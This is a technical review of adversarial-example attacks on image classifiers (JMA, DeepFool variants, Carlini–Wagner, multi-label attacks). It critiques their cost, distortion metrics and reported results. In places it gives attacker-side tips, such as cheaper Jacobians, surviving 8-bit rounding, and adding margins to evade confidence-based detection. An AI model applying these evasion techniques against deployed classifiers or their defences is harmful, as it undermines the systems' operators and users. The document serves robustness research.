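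Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, correct the direction more abruptly. They found that DeepFool's perturbations often still worked when shortened by nearly 10 per cent. Where the boundary is smooth, the smallest perturbation must meet it at a right angle, but many of DeepFool's did not, even after shortening. The main version of their attack runs DeepFool until the label changes, then keeps only the part of the total perturbation that lies along the gradient at the new image. This would turn (1, 0.5) into (1, 0) in one step. If that part alone does not change the label, the attack repeats both stages.

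On CIFAR-10, this reduced the median length from 0.15 to 0.10 but raised the number of gradient computations from 14 to 32. Correcting the direction three times after every DeepFool step reduced the median only to 0.14. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues suspect that repeated corrections undo some of the progress towards the boundary.

### Choosing ε

A larger ε usually means fewer iterations but more distortion. Tondi and colleagues measure distortion by the mean squared error of the pixel values. On a classifier with 2,000 ImageNet classes, raising ε from 0.1 to 1 increased this error elevenfold, while the success rate rose from 99 to 100 per cent. On VOC2012, with target label combinations taken from the training set, raising ε from 0.05 to 1 increased the error fifteenfold. The attack succeeded on every image at both settings, so the increase cannot come from including harder images.

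There are at least two possible reasons. A long step relies on an old Jacobian for longer, so the path may bend away from the route of least effort. And if the implementation follows the pseudocode's binary search, any overshoot from the last small step remains in the final image.

Very small steps can reduce the success rate. On an ordinary classifier of German traffic signs, JMA succeeded on 81 per cent of images with ε = 0.05 and on 98 per cent with ε = 0.6. The mean squared error rose from 0.00016 to 0.00043, though part of the increase may come from the extra images it succeeded on, which were probably harder to attack. Small steps can use up the limit of 200 iterations, and the Jacobian lost rank only in longer runs. The step size hardly mattered with code words on CIFAR-10, where the attack succeeded on every image at each setting and raising ε tenfold, from 0.05 to 0.5, increased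 the error by about a third.

Because ε is a Euclidean length, its effect on individual pixels depends on the size of the image. A step of 0.1 corresponds to a typical change of 0.46 grey levels in a 32 by 32 colour image, but only 0.07 in a 224 by 224 image. A change of 0.07 is close to the shortest median range that Szymkowiak and colleagues found in random directions, and well beyond the range along the leading singular direction in most of their encoders. Even JMA's smaller steps may therefore leave the region where the Jacobian is accurate.

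A fixed ε can also exceed the remaining distance. If the full step is 0.01 long and narrowly fails, a step of 0.5 in the same direction goes 50 times as far. Capping the step at a small multiple of δ*'s length would prevent this. An attacker could also start with a large ε and, after a success, repeat the attack with a smaller one, keeping the shorter successful perturbation.

### When the Jacobian loses rank

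JMA's dual contains no matrix inverse, as the "cat", "dog" and "fox" example illustrated, so a Jacobian without full rank stops the attack only if the linearised conditions contradict one another. With full rank they cannot, at least before pixel limits are applied, because every displacement of the internal code is possible. Without full rank, whether they contradict one another depends on the target.

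Suppose two labels' logits depend only on pixel p, rising by 1 and 2 respectively for each unit increase in p. If both must rise by at least 1, raising p by 1 is enough. If the first must rise and the second must fall, each by at least 1, no change to p can do both. The solver first raises p by 1 to meet the first condition, then changes the perturbation to −0.5 to meet the second, and keeps alternating between these values. In each round, the two weights grow by 1.5 and 0.75.

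The iterative backward-error attack has the same limitation. Its pseudocode computes a pseudo-inverse on each pass, but the optimisation problem does not use it.

Contradictory constraints rule out a solution only under the current linear approximation. One way to continue is to add a small positive number μ to each diagonal entry of A(JJᵀ)Aᵀ. This is equivalent to allowing violations but penalising their squared size, and the dual then always has a solution. In the impossible example, a very small μ would lower p by about 0.2, the change that minimises the sum of the squared violations. The attacker could move a short distance in that direction and recompute the Jacobian, in the hope that the two logits respond differently there, though this may not work.

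The solver must also avoid dividing by zero when a condition has a zero gradient. If the condition already holds, the solver can skip it. If it does not hold, then to first order no small change to the image will help, and the attacker needs a different starting point.

### Signs of failure and remedies

- If the logits move in the right direction but not far enough, try a longer step along the same line, or take a short step and recompute the Jacobian.
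- If clipping removes much of the perturbation, add the pixel limits to the problem. A cheaper approximation is to hold the clipped pixels fixed and solve again for the others.
- If the steps add up to much more than the length of the total perturbation, the path is bending. Minimise the total instead of the next step.
- If the final image is well inside the target region, search back towards the original and repeat the attack with a smaller ε.
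- If the solver's weights keep growing while the perturbation alternates between the same values, the linearised conditions contradict one another. Allow small violations, or restart from a slightly different image.

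## Counting iterations, running time and distortion

Tondi and colleagues report that JMA needed 12.11 iterations on average to attack an image on their 2,000-class ImageNet classifier, while the Carlini–Wagner attack often takes hundreds or thousands. But JMA's main iterations are slow because each one computes a whole Jacobian. The 12.11 iterations took 160 seconds, or about 13 seconds each.

### What a Jacobian costs

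Each iteration of an ordinary gradient attack runs the image forward through the network once, then works backward through the layers once to get the gradient. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Walking on the Edge*, therefore measure computation by counting gradients. This is fair for the attacks they compare, because all five iterative attacks took between 1.08 and 1.53 seconds per image to run 100 iterations on an ImageNet classifier.

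A backward pass gives one weighted sum of the Jacobian's rows. A gradient attack needs only one sum per iteration, but JMA needs the rows separately, which takes one backward pass per code entry. That means 10 passes for a ten-class classifier, 20 for a classifier with 20 labels, and 2,000 for the ImageNet classifier. On ImageNet, about 7.1 of the 12.11 iterations computed a Jacobian, and the rest were steps of the final binary search. The attack therefore used roughly 14,000 backward passes per image and took about 22 seconds per Jacobian.

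Tondi and colleagues attribute the long running time to the solver, which has to set 1,999 weights. Computing the Jacobian probably accounts for a good part of it too. Each backward pass through their network, the vision transformer ViT-B/16, takes about 35 billion arithmetic operations for a 224 by 224 image, and their graphics card can do at most about 13 trillion per second. The 2,000 passes needed for the Jacobian would therefore take at least five seconds.

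Their code-word classifiers are ensembles of networks that share only the first six layers. The gradient of a loss that involves every logit has to go back through all the branches, whereas a row of the Jacobian needs only its own branch and the shared layers. A full Jacobian therefore takes much less computation than n such gradients.

### Making the Jacobian cheaper

The backward passes for different logits are independent, so a graphics card can run many of them at once. A simple method is to put n copies of the image in a batch, add up the first logit of the first copy, the second logit of the second copy and so on, and take the gradient of the total. The gradient with respect to each copy is one row of J.

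Batching saves time by keeping the processor busy, but it doesn't reduce the amount of arithmetic, and it uses more memory because each copy needs its own intermediate values at every layer. The Jacobian also takes up memory. With 2,000 rows and 150,528 columns, it needs 1.2 gigabytes at four bytes per number. An attacker who runs out of memory can compute the rows in groups of, say, 50.

For a one-hot classifier with many classes, most rivals cannot overtake the target, so the attacker can start with only the target and its 49 strongest rivals. This takes 50 backward passes instead of 2,000. After solving this smaller problem, the attacker computes Jδ, the predicted change in every logit, in a single pass of forward-mode differentiation (which carries derivatives from input to output). If no omitted class overtakes the target, the perturbation is also the smallest for the full linearised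 problem, because leaving out conditions cannot make the smallest perturbation larger. If an omitted class does overtake the target, the attacker adds it and solves again.

The attacker can also avoid writing out J. The solver needs the margins A(JJᵀ)Aᵀλ + b. One backward pass gives JᵀAᵀλ, and one forward-mode pass multiplies the result by J. A solver that uses only these products needs two passes per step, however many classes there are. The coordinate-wise solver needs individual entries of A(JJᵀ)Aᵀ, so the attacker would have to replace it with something like projected gradient descent on the weights λ. This is faster if the new solver converges in far fewer than 1,000 steps on the 2,000-class problem.

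When gradients are unavailable, the attacker can estimate J by finite differences, changing one input value by a small amount h and dividing the resulting change in the code by h. Each trial gives a column of J instead of a row, so the number of trials depends on the size of the image. A 32 by 32 colour image needs 3,072 trials plus one for the original, and a 224 by 224 image needs more than 150,000. For a one-hot classifier, the logarithms of the probabilities can stand in for the logits, because the two differ only by an amount that is the same for every class. If the system accepts only 8-bit images, h cannot be smaller than one grey level.

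### Decoding JMA's count

Tondi and colleagues define JMA's iteration count as

(v − 1) + 6,

where v is the number of passes through the main loop, each with a new Jacobian, and 6 is the number of binary-search steps at the end. An image that JMA defeats on the first pass therefore has a count of 6. Subtracting 5 from the count gives the number of Jacobians. The search steps need only a forward pass each.

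The average count was 6.10 for the CIFAR-10 code-word classifier with ε = 0.5. Each image that needed more than one step added at least 1 to the total, so the attack succeeded in one step on at least 90 per cent of images. On VOC2012, with target label combinations from the training set and ε = 1, the average was 6.42, so the attack succeeded in one step on at least 58 per cent. The one-step shares would be higher if some images needed many steps.

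Tondi and colleagues take these results to confirm that the network is close to linear around the image. How strongly the results support this depends on what counts as a step. In their pseudocode, the first pass adds the full perturbation δ*, and ε matters only if that fails, so the one-step share should be the same for every ε. But they also remark that a small ε can make an attack take several steps when one would have been enough. That would make sense if their implementation moved the image by ε from the start. A one-step success with a large ε would then mean that a long step in the computed direction reached the target region and binary search shortened it afterwards. This would be good evidence that the linear approximation gave a useful direction, but weaker evidence that it predicted the right distance.

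### Carlini–Wagner counts and running times

Tondi and colleagues say their iteration counts for the Carlini–Wagner attack and its variants include only the run with the final value of the trade-off constant c, so they recommend comparing running times.

The multi-label version of the attack shows how misleading an iteration count can be. On the CIFAR-10 code-word classifier, it averaged 49.57 iterations and 1,409 seconds, or 28 seconds per iteration. LOTS, which also computes one gradient per iteration, took 0.22 seconds per iteration on the same classifier. If the multi-label attack actually ran ten rounds of 1,000 steps, as its settings allowed, each step took 0.14 seconds, which is more plausible.

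The standard attack's iteration count is harder to interpret. On the one-hot traffic-sign classifier, the attack took about 0.53 seconds per counted iteration with both five and ten rounds of search. If the count included only the last round, doubling the number of rounds should have roughly doubled the time per counted iteration. An earlier version of the JMA paper described the iteration limit as applying to all the rounds together, which fits these times better.

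Depending on the measure, JMA's advantage on that classifier varies enormously. With ε = 0.6, JMA averaged 16.20 iterations and 2.46 seconds. The longest Carlini–Wagner setting averaged 3,577.5 iterations and 1,885 seconds. JMA therefore used about 220 times fewer iterations and 770 times less time. But its 11.2 Jacobians, with 43 rows each for the 43 kinds of traffic sign, add up to about 480 backward passes, only seven times fewer than the Carlini–Wagner count. (The gap would be wider if that count does leave out earlier rounds.)

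Running time includes work that iteration counts omit, but it also depends on the software and hardware. Zhang and colleagues ran 100 Carlini–Wagner iterations in 1.53 seconds per image on InceptionV3, a large ImageNet network. That is 0.015 seconds per iteration, about 35 times faster than on the traffic-sign classifier. Differences in graphics cards, batching of images, and uncounted iterations could all contribute to this gap. Much of a speed-up of several hundred times may therefore be due to a slow implementation of the rival attack.

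Some of the published times are also inconsistent. For the attack designed specifically for code words, the text gives 558 seconds on CIFAR-10 with the longest setting, while the table gives 2,173. Tondi and colleagues say they counted any attack that took longer than an hour as a failure, yet one setting of the multi-label Carlini–Wagner attack averaged 4,507 seconds on MS-COCO. The total number of forward and backward passes would be a better basis for comparison than time or iterations. Cinà and colleagues limit this total in AttackBench.

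### Mean square or root mean square?

Tondi and colleagues call their distortion measure the mean square error, but the formula they give is

‖δ‖₂ / √(H × W × 3),

where H and W are the height and width of the image and 3 is the number of colour channels. This is the root mean square, the typical change to a pixel value. The mean square error would be its square.

The two readings imply very different perturbation sizes. JMA's smallest reported distortion on CIFAR-10 is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. If this is a mean square, the perturbation has a Euclidean length of √(1.1 × 10⁻⁴ × 3,072), or about 0.58, and a typical pixel value changes by 2.7 grey levels out of 255. If it is a root mean square, the length is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ × √3,072, or about 0.006, and the typical change is 0.03 grey levels.

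The earlier version of the paper shows that the reported figures are mean squares and that the formula is wrong. It reports the same runs with the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of image quality in decibels. For pixel values between 0 and 1, this ratio is −10 log₁₀ of the mean square error. JMA's ratio on the traffic-sign code-word classifier with ε = 0.05 was 39.12 decibels, which converts to a mean square error of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, the figure in the later version. A root mean square of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ would have given about 78 decibels.

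There is also a smaller uncertainty about the length of the CIFAR-10 perturbation, because the earlier formula divides by H × W and leaves out the three colour channels. If the software did the same, the length is 0.34 instead of 0.58. The usual definition includes the channels, so 0.58 is more likely.

### Averages that leave out failures

A failed attack has no meaningful distortion, so researchers usually average distortion over only the images where the attack succeeds. The averages for two attacks with different success rates therefore cover different sets of images.

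Suppose attack A succeeds on the easier half of the images, with perturbations of length 0.2, and fails on the rest. Attack B finds the same perturbations for the easier half and also succeeds on the harder half, with perturbations of length 0.6. B is at least as good on every image, but its average perturbation length over successful images is 0.4, twice that of A.

Zhang and colleagues ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10 with a total of 100 iterations. When they divided these among five values of the trade-off constant, the attack succeeded on 99 per cent of images, with an average perturbation length of 0.56. When they used all 100 on one value, the average fell to 0.38, but the success rate also fell, to 87 per cent. The share of all images on which the attack succeeded with a perturbation no longer than 0.7 fell from 81 to 76 per cent. This measure counts failures against the attack,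 and the version with the lower average did worse on it.

Tondi and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a test where the attacks had to change ten of VOC2012's 20 labels. The multi-label Carlini–Wagner attack had a lower average distortion than JMA, but JMA succeeded on an additional 16 per cent of images, which probably needed larger perturbations. Comparing the attacks only on images where both succeeded would remove this effect. Taking the median over all images, with each failure counted as an infinitely large perturbation, would also remove it, provided that more than half the attacks succeed.

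Iteration counts have the same bias. On the one-hot traffic-sign classifier with ε = 0.05, JMA averaged 51 iterations over the 81 per cent of images on which it succeeded. If every failed attack ran to the 200-iteration limit, the average over all images was about 79.

Of the 15 distortion figures for the traffic-sign code-word classifier, 14 match the earlier decibel figures exactly after conversion and rounding. This suggests that Tondi and colleagues converted the decibel averages instead of recalculating the averages from each image's squared error. A decibel average converts to the geometric mean of the squared errors, which gives less weight to badly distorted images than the ordinary mean does. For two images with squared errors of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, the ordinary mean is about 5 × 10⁻⁴ but the geometric mean is 10⁻⁴.

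### Saving the result as an 8-bit image

Most image files store each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. If an attack changes a value by less than 0.5 on this scale, rounding restores the original.

This matters for JMA's smallest perturbations. The last column below estimates how much of a perturbation's effect remains after rounding. It assumes a linear network, a perturbation that follows a single gradient, and pixel changes that follow a bell curve.

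| Test | Mean square error | Typical change in grey levels | Effect left after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, code words | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.7 | nearly 100% |
| VOC2012, targets from the training set | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.38 | 88% |
| NUS-WIDE, all labels switched off | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.21 | 21% |

On VOC2012, rounding would cancel the change to about four-fifths of the pixel values. Most of the effect would survive because the larger changes, which matter most, would round up to a full grey level. But JMA's binary search leaves the image barely inside the target region, so losing even 12 per cent of the effect could return it to its original labels. On NUS-WIDE, rounding would remove most of the perturbation. More of the effect would survive if real pixel changes are more concentrated than a bell curve, which they may be.

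JMA's pseudocode clips pixel values to the legal range but does not round them. Tondi, JMA's first author, had already found that rounding tended to cancel the small perturbations of existing attacks on networks that detect edited photographs (*Pixel-domain Adversarial Examples Against CNN-based Manipulation Detectors*, 2018). Carlini and Wagner also found that they could not ignore rounding with perturbations as small as theirs, although it rarely affected the fast gradient sign method when pixel values changed by 10 per cent. They rounded every image before measuring success. When rounding spoiled an attack, they could repair it with a greedy search that changed one pixel value at a time.

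Zhang and colleagues measured how rounding affects untargeted attacks on InceptionV3. Projected gradient descent made the network misclassify 61 per cent of ImageNet images with perturbations of Euclidean length 1 or less, but none within that length when rounding was applied. Each image has 268,203 values, so ordinary rounding errors alone have a combined Euclidean length of about 0.59.

The timing of rounding to whole grey levels made a large difference to their own attack, which first crosses the decision boundary and then moves along it to shorten the perturbation. With 100 gradient computations, rounding only at the end gave an average perturbation length of 1.43. Rounding after every iteration reduced this to 0.32, because later iterations could correct the rounding errors. Adjusting the length of each step to allow for rounding reduced it further to 0.28, compared with 0.16 without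 rounding.

*Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses* (2020) takes the unrounded result of any attack and rounds each pixel value up or down, rather than always to the nearest level. It chooses the combination that is hardest to detect while keeping the image adversarial. With two options for each of n pixel values, there are 2ⁿ combinations, which is too many to try.

JMA could also round each candidate image before checking its label, both in the main loop and in the binary search. This would add almost no computation, and every reported success would be an image that the attacker could save unchanged. If the rounded image failed, the attacker could lengthen the perturbation slightly and try again.

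## Results against gradient-based iterative attacks

In its published tests, JMA reaches the target output much faster than most rival attacks. It also usually needs a smaller perturbation on code-word and multi-label classifiers, but on a one-hot classifier it distorts the image more than the Carlini–Wagner attack does. Some of the rival attacks appear to have run badly, so JMA's lead may be smaller than it looks.

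For each test, Tondi and colleagues drew 200 images at random and gave each a random target different from its true label. They used only images that the classifier labelled correctly, except on MS-COCO and NUS-WIDE, where it always gets some labels wrong. An attack succeeded only if the output matched the target exactly within an hour. They required no extra margin of confidence, so each attack only had to cross the decision boundary.

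With 200 images, a success rate of 90 per cent has a margin of error of about four points, so a lead of a few points is weak evidence that one attack is better. The distortion figures below are mean square errors over successful attacks, so an error four times as large means a perturbation twice as long.

### One-hot classifiers

The one-hot test used only the original Carlini–Wagner attack for comparison. The classifier recognised German traffic signs with 99.5 per cent accuracy.

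| Attack | Success rate | Mean square error (× 10⁻⁴) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| JMA, ε = 0.05 | 81% | 1.6 | 7.4 |
| JMA, ε = 0.2 | 94% | 2.6 | 4.4 |
| JMA, ε = 0.6 | 98% | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Carlini–Wagner, up to 2,000 steps a round | 75% | 0.77 | 875 |
| Carlini–Wagner, up to 5,000 steps a round | 82% | 0.79 | 1,885 |

The first and last rows give the fairest comparison because their success rates almost match. JMA was about 250 times faster, but its error was twice as large, which makes its perturbations about 40 per cent longer. The slower attack therefore gave a better estimate of how far an image is from the decision boundary.

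Tondi and colleagues attribute the extra distortion to JMA's tendency to change all the output scores, while the Carlini–Wagner attack mainly raises the target's. That can't be the whole explanation, because if changing only the target's logit took the least effort, JMA's solver would return that solution, at least in a linear network. The iterations are a likelier cause, since JMA minimises each new step instead of the total perturbation, whereas the Carlini–Wagner attack penalises the total throughout.

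The Carlini–Wagner attack also seems to have run below full strength, since its success rate was still rising when the limit went from 2,000 to 5,000 steps. There is a similar sign in an earlier paper with two of the same authors, *Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes* (Zhang, Tondi and colleagues, 2020), where the strongest Carlini–Wagner setting succeeded on only 78 per cent of images against an ordinary one-hot MNIST classifier. Carlini and Wagner's own runs on MNIST always succeeded once the trade-off constant exceeded 1, and ten rounds of search starting from 0.1 should easily reach that value. The networks differ, but this attack shouldn't fail a fifth of the time against an undefended digit classifier.

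Tondi and colleagues tested only JMA, and no competing attacks, on the task with 2,000 ImageNet classes. They describe its distortion as similar to that on traffic signs, but in their tables the ImageNet distortion is 20 to 55 times smaller at the same step size.

### The backward-error attack on handwritten digits

Beerens and Higham tested the backward-error attack on a much smaller problem. Their main network takes the 784 pixel values of an MNIST digit, has one hidden layer of 100 units, and classifies 97 per cent of test images correctly.

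They first looked at how the perturbation shrinks over successive passes of the iterative attack, each of which adds a fraction α = 0.1 of the computed change. They chose 30 passes based on the curve for one image, which they say resembles the curves for others. The step size helps explain that number. In a linear network, 30 passes would move the image 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96 per cent, of the way to the boundary, so the last Jacobians come from close to where the image will cross.

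They then ran 900 targeted attacks, aiming each of 100 images at all nine wrong digits. The iterative attack needed clearly smaller perturbations than the one-step version. It also outperformed the two attacks that change only a digit's ink, which have fewer pixels to alter. All four attacks belong to the backward-error family, so the test does not compare them with other targeted attacks such as Carlini–Wagner.

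The comparison with outside methods used untargeted attacks. For each image, Beerens and Higham compared the best of the iterative attack's nine results with the results of DeepFool and the Euclidean version of projected gradient descent. They rescaled every attack's perturbation in the same way. The backward-error attack performed slightly better.

The paper suggests that the backward-error attack leads because it optimises over the output as well as the perturbation, and because it iterates to improve the linear approximation. Neither reason distinguishes it much from DeepFool, which also iterates and would find the same untargeted answer on a linear network. The backward-error attack adds control of the total perturbation, pixel limits inside the optimisation, and short steps. It also requires far more computation, since 30 passes for each of nine targets take 270 Jacobians per image.

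Some targets required much smaller perturbations than others. In a run of 1,000 images, the easiest digit to turn a 4 into was 9 in 64 per cent of cases, and the easiest to turn a 3 into was 5 in 57 per cent. Attacks with random targets, like those in the JMA tests, therefore need larger perturbations on average than attacks where the attacker can choose the target freely.

Replacing the smooth activation function with ReLU made little difference. A convolutional network with 99 per cent accuracy was harder to attack with small Euclidean perturbations. When Beerens and Higham estimated the Jacobian by finite differences instead of using exact derivatives, the results were essentially identical. They conclude that the attack works in a black-box setting, although it still requires the network's numerical outputs, not just its labels.

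### Code-word classifiers

Code-word classifiers are where JMA does best against attacks with a comparable purpose. The strongest specialised rival is the one that Zhang, Tondi and colleagues built for these networks, which the JMA papers call the ECOC attack. It minimises

‖δ‖ − λ · min(2t₁z₁, …, 2tₙzₙ, c),

where tᵢ is the target string's value in position i, zᵢ is the logit there, λ sets the trade-off with perturbation size, and c is a confidence threshold. The minimum picks out the logit that is furthest from having the right sign, so the attack works on one position at a time until all of them have reached the threshold.

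This is more than the classifier requires. In the traffic-sign code, the strings have 32 values and any two differ in 16 positions. If every squashed output were exactly +1 or −1, the target would still win with seven wrong signs. The ECOC attack keeps the smallest successful perturbation it finds, but it doesn't look for the set of positions that would take the least effort to change. JMA's inequalities allow it to leave hard-to-change positions alone.

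The table gives each rival's setting with the highest success rate.

| Data | Attack | Success rate | Mean square error (× 10⁻⁴) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | JMA, ε = 0.05 | 93% | 1.2 | 18 |
| | JMA, ε = 0.1 | 98% | 1.5 | 9.4 |
| | ECOC attack | 93% | 1.9 | 2,313 |
| | LOTS | 40% | 1.2 | 98 |
| | Carlini–Wagner | 31% | 1.1 | 1,454 |
| CIFAR-10 | JMA, ε = 0.05 | 100% | 1.1 | 3.1 |
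| | LOTS | 100% | 2.6 | 8.6 |
| | Carlini–Wagner | 99% | 1.6 | 340 |
| | ECOC attack | 99% | 1.9 | 2,173 |
| MNIST | JMA, ε = 0.05 | 95% | 39 | 197 |
| | JMA, ε = 0.5 | 100% | 58 | 46 |
| | LOTS | 78% | 43 | 600 |
| | ECOC attack | 73% | 60 | 2,755 |
| | Carlini–Wagner | 52% | 87 | 841 |

On traffic signs, JMA with ε = 0.05 matches the ECOC attack's success rate with perturbations about 20 per cent smaller. With ε = 0.1, it succeeds more often, distorts the images less, and takes 9 seconds instead of 2,313. This is the clearest advantage in the JMA papers, because JMA does better on all three measures at once.

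JMA's lead over Carlini–Wagner on CIFAR-10 is smaller than the text of the paper suggests. Tondi and colleagues quote a 49 per cent success rate for Carlini–Wagner, but that is from its weakest setting, five rounds of 100 steps. With ten rounds of up to 2,000 steps, it succeeded on 99 per cent of images. Compared with that stronger setting, JMA's perturbations are about 17 per cent shorter, which is a useful gain. LOTS, which matches an average target code, also succeeded on every image and took under nine seconds, but its perturbations were about 50 per cent longer than JMA's.

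According to the text, JMA achieves complete success on MNIST at an error of 2.3 × 10⁻³, but the lowest error in the table with complete success is 5.8 × 10⁻³, two and a half times as large. With ε = 0.05, JMA still has a higher success rate and lower distortion than LOTS, the best rival.

The running times are less reliable than the success rates. In their 2020 tests, Zhang, Tondi and colleagues used ten rounds of 2,000 steps and needed about 800 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for the ECOC attack and 1,000 for Carlini–Wagner. The JMA tests used the same nominal setting and similar graphics cards, but the ECOC attack took 2,173 seconds, almost three times as long, and Carlini–Wagner took 340, about a third as long. JMA needed only a few seconds, so it is faster by either set of figures.

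### Confidence and the code-word defence

The researchers who proposed code words as a defence reported that this defence cut the success rate of untargeted Carlini–Wagner attacks on CIFAR-10 from 100 to 29 per cent. They also found that the classifier tended to classify adversarial images with low confidence, which might help a defender detect them.

Zhang, Tondi and colleagues undermined both findings. On 300 CIFAR-10 images, their targeted attack succeeded 98.6 per cent of the time, and a Carlini–Wagner attack adapted to code words succeeded 92.6 per cent. Raising the threshold c from 0 to 5 increased the average probability of the target class from 0.546 to 0.993, above the 0.908 that the classifier gave the correct class on clean images. It also roughly doubled the mean square error and reduced the success rate from 88 to 83 per cent.

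JMA stops just inside the target region, so a confidence check might catch many of its adversarial examples. An attacker could avoid this by subtracting a margin from the right-hand side of every inequality, which would move the target point further inside without making the dual harder to solve. The reported distortions would then no longer apply, because they all come from tests with zero margin.

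### Could projected gradient descent attack code words?

Tondi and colleagues left projected gradient descent and the AutoAttack package out of their tests. They say these attacks apply only to single-label classification and would need a suitable loss function for code words or multiple labels. This doesn't explain why they left the attacks out of the one-hot traffic-sign test, where both apply directly. Someone had also supplied the loss function for code words four years before the first JMA preprint.

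*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) re-examined the code-word defence, among others, using adaptive attacks, which are designed around a particular defence. The code-word defence's reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 57 per cent when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 0.031, or about 8 grey levels, and still nearly 40 per cent when the limit was 0.5. At that limit an attacker can turn any image uniformly grey, so no ten-class classifier could really keep 40 per cent accuracy. The published attacks must have been failing for some reason other than the defence's robustness.

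Tramèr and colleagues found a likely cause in the code. To compute the loss, the code squashed each network's output, took a logarithm, applied a softmax and took another logarithm, which made the gradients numerically unstable. After they removed the squashing and the first logarithm and switched to Carlini and Wagner's logit-gap loss, ordinary projected gradient descent brought accuracy below 20 per cent.

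They got it below 5 per cent by targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn, starting five times from different random points, and counting a success at any of a run's 100 steps, not only the last. This takes a lot of computation, up to 4,500 steps per image, but it shows that projected gradient descent can attack code words once the loss fits the decoder. They also broke a related defence, which gives each class a fixed point and predicts the class whose point is nearest. Minimising the squared distance to each point brought its accuracy below 0.5 per cent. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) also cites the custom-loss attack as significantly reducing the code-word defence's robustness.

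Zhang, Tondi and colleagues knew of this result but set it aside because the attack was untargeted. Each run aimed at a particular class, though, so a targeted version could use the same loss and count a run as a success only if the network outputs that class.

It is unclear whether projected gradient descent would match JMA on distortion. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.031 produces a Euclidean distortion of about 1.7, roughly three times JMA's average in its lowest-distortion CIFAR-10 test. A fair comparison would limit Euclidean distortion and search for the smallest limit at which the attack succeeds, as in AttackBench.

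*Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes* (2023) found that ensembles resist attack better when their base classifiers are independent and the code strings stay well separated. *Contrastive ECOC* (2025) replaces the fixed code with a learned one. The JMA tests used fixed Hadamard codes and networks that shared their first six layers, so they don't cover these newer designs.

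### The rival multi-label attacks

The main multi-label rival is an extension of the Carlini–Wagner attack, ML-C&W for short. It adds a penalty for every label whose logit is on the wrong side of its threshold:

Σⱼ max(0, γ − cₜⱼzⱼ(x + δ)),

where cₜⱼ is +1 if the attacker wants label j on and −1 if not, and γ is a confidence margin. Gradient descent reduces this sum together with the size of the perturbation, and a binary search adjusts the balance between them. Unlike the original attack, it works on all the labels at once.

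Comparing the attacks by mean square error puts MLA-LP at a disadvantage, because MLA-LP minimises the largest pixel change instead. Its original tests also changed only one label at a time. SemA-ML, a fourth rival besides LOTS, searches a graph of label dependencies to try to keep the predicted labels consistent.

One informative rival is missing. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Showing Many Labels in Multi-label Classification Models*, write down the problem behind the multi-label version of DeepFool as

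minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to −cₜ ⊙ (f(x) + Jδ) ≤ 0,

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry and f(x) is the list of label scores. These are JMA's sign conditions, with the squashed scores in place of logits. DeepFool's extension searches greedily instead of solving the problem exactly, so a test of the two side by side would have shown how much JMA gains from its solver. Tondi and colleagues omitted the DeepFool version because earlier work found it always inferior to ML-C&W.

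### Changing two to twenty labels on VOC2012

The most detailed multi-label tests used InceptionV3, a convolutional network, on the 20 labels of VOC2012. In the easiest test, the target combinations came from the training set and differed from the original combination by about two labels. In the others, Tondi and colleagues reversed 5 or 10 randomly chosen labels, or all 20.

| Labels to change | Attack | Success rate | Mean square error (× 10⁻⁶) | Seconds per image |
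|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2 | JMA, ε = 0.05 | 100% | 2.2 | 26 |
| | JMA, ε = 0.1 | 100% | 2.6 | 15 |
| | JMA, ε = 0.5 | 100% | 11 | 7.3 |
| | ML-C&W | 100% | 6.3 | 470 |
| 5 | JMA, ε = 0.2 | 95% | 30 | 79 |
| | ML-C&W | 90% | 29 | 420 |
| 10 | JMA, ε = 0.1 | 56% | 43 | 397 |
| | JMA, ε = 0.5 | 88% | 270 | 278 |
| | ML-C&W, up to 3,000 steps a round | 58% | 33 | 1,461 |
| | ML-C&W, up to 5,000 steps a round | 72% | 34 | 2,184 |
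| 20 | JMA, ε = 0.5 | 26% | 1,100 | 1,677 |
| | ML-C&W | 0% | – | – |

Tondi and colleagues say that JMA is about 64 times faster than ML-C&W in the two-label test and has lower distortion, but it achieves these results at different settings. It is about 64 times faster at ε = 0.5, where its distortion is 1.7 times that of ML-C&W. At the setting with the least distortion, JMA is 18 times faster. The best compromise is ε = 0.1, where JMA is 31 times faster and has less than half the distortion of ML-C&W.

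The other attacks did worse even when they had to change only two labels. LOTS succeeded on 66 per cent of images, MLA-LP on 58 per cent and SemA-ML on 12 per cent. MLA-LP and SemA-ML never succeeded with five or ten labels.

With five labels to change, JMA leads ML-C&W by five points, which is about the size of the sampling error, and their distortions are nearly equal. JMA was about five times faster.

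At ten labels, JMA succeeds more often than ML-C&W but with much more distortion. Its best setting succeeded on 88 per cent of images with an error of 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, against 72 per cent and 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ for ML-C&W. JMA's error was eight times as large, which makes its perturbations nearly three times as long. The extra images that JMA attacked can hardly explain the whole gap, even if they were harder. If JMA had matched ML-C&W's average error on 72 per cent of the images, the other 16 per cent would have needed an average error of about 1.3 × 10⁻³, roughly 40 times ML-C&W's average.

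At the settings where the two attacks had nearly equal success rates, 56 and 58 per cent, ML-C&W again had the smaller error and JMA was nearly four times as fast. On this network, JMA succeeds more often and takes less time, but ML-C&W finds shorter perturbations when it succeeds. The JMA paper's abstract describes changing half the labels as "out of reach of all the attacks proposed so far", but its own tests contradict this, because ML-C&W did so on 72 per cent of images.

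JMA failed on every image when it had to reverse all 20 labels within 200 or 500 iterations. With a limit of 2,000, it succeeded on about a quarter of the images, changing a typical pixel value by 8 grey levels.

### What the share of correct labels measures

For failed attacks, it would help to know how many labels changed. Tondi and colleagues report what they describe as the average percentage of labels successfully modified. Judging by the numbers, this is the share of all labels that match the target at the end of the attack, including those that never had to change.

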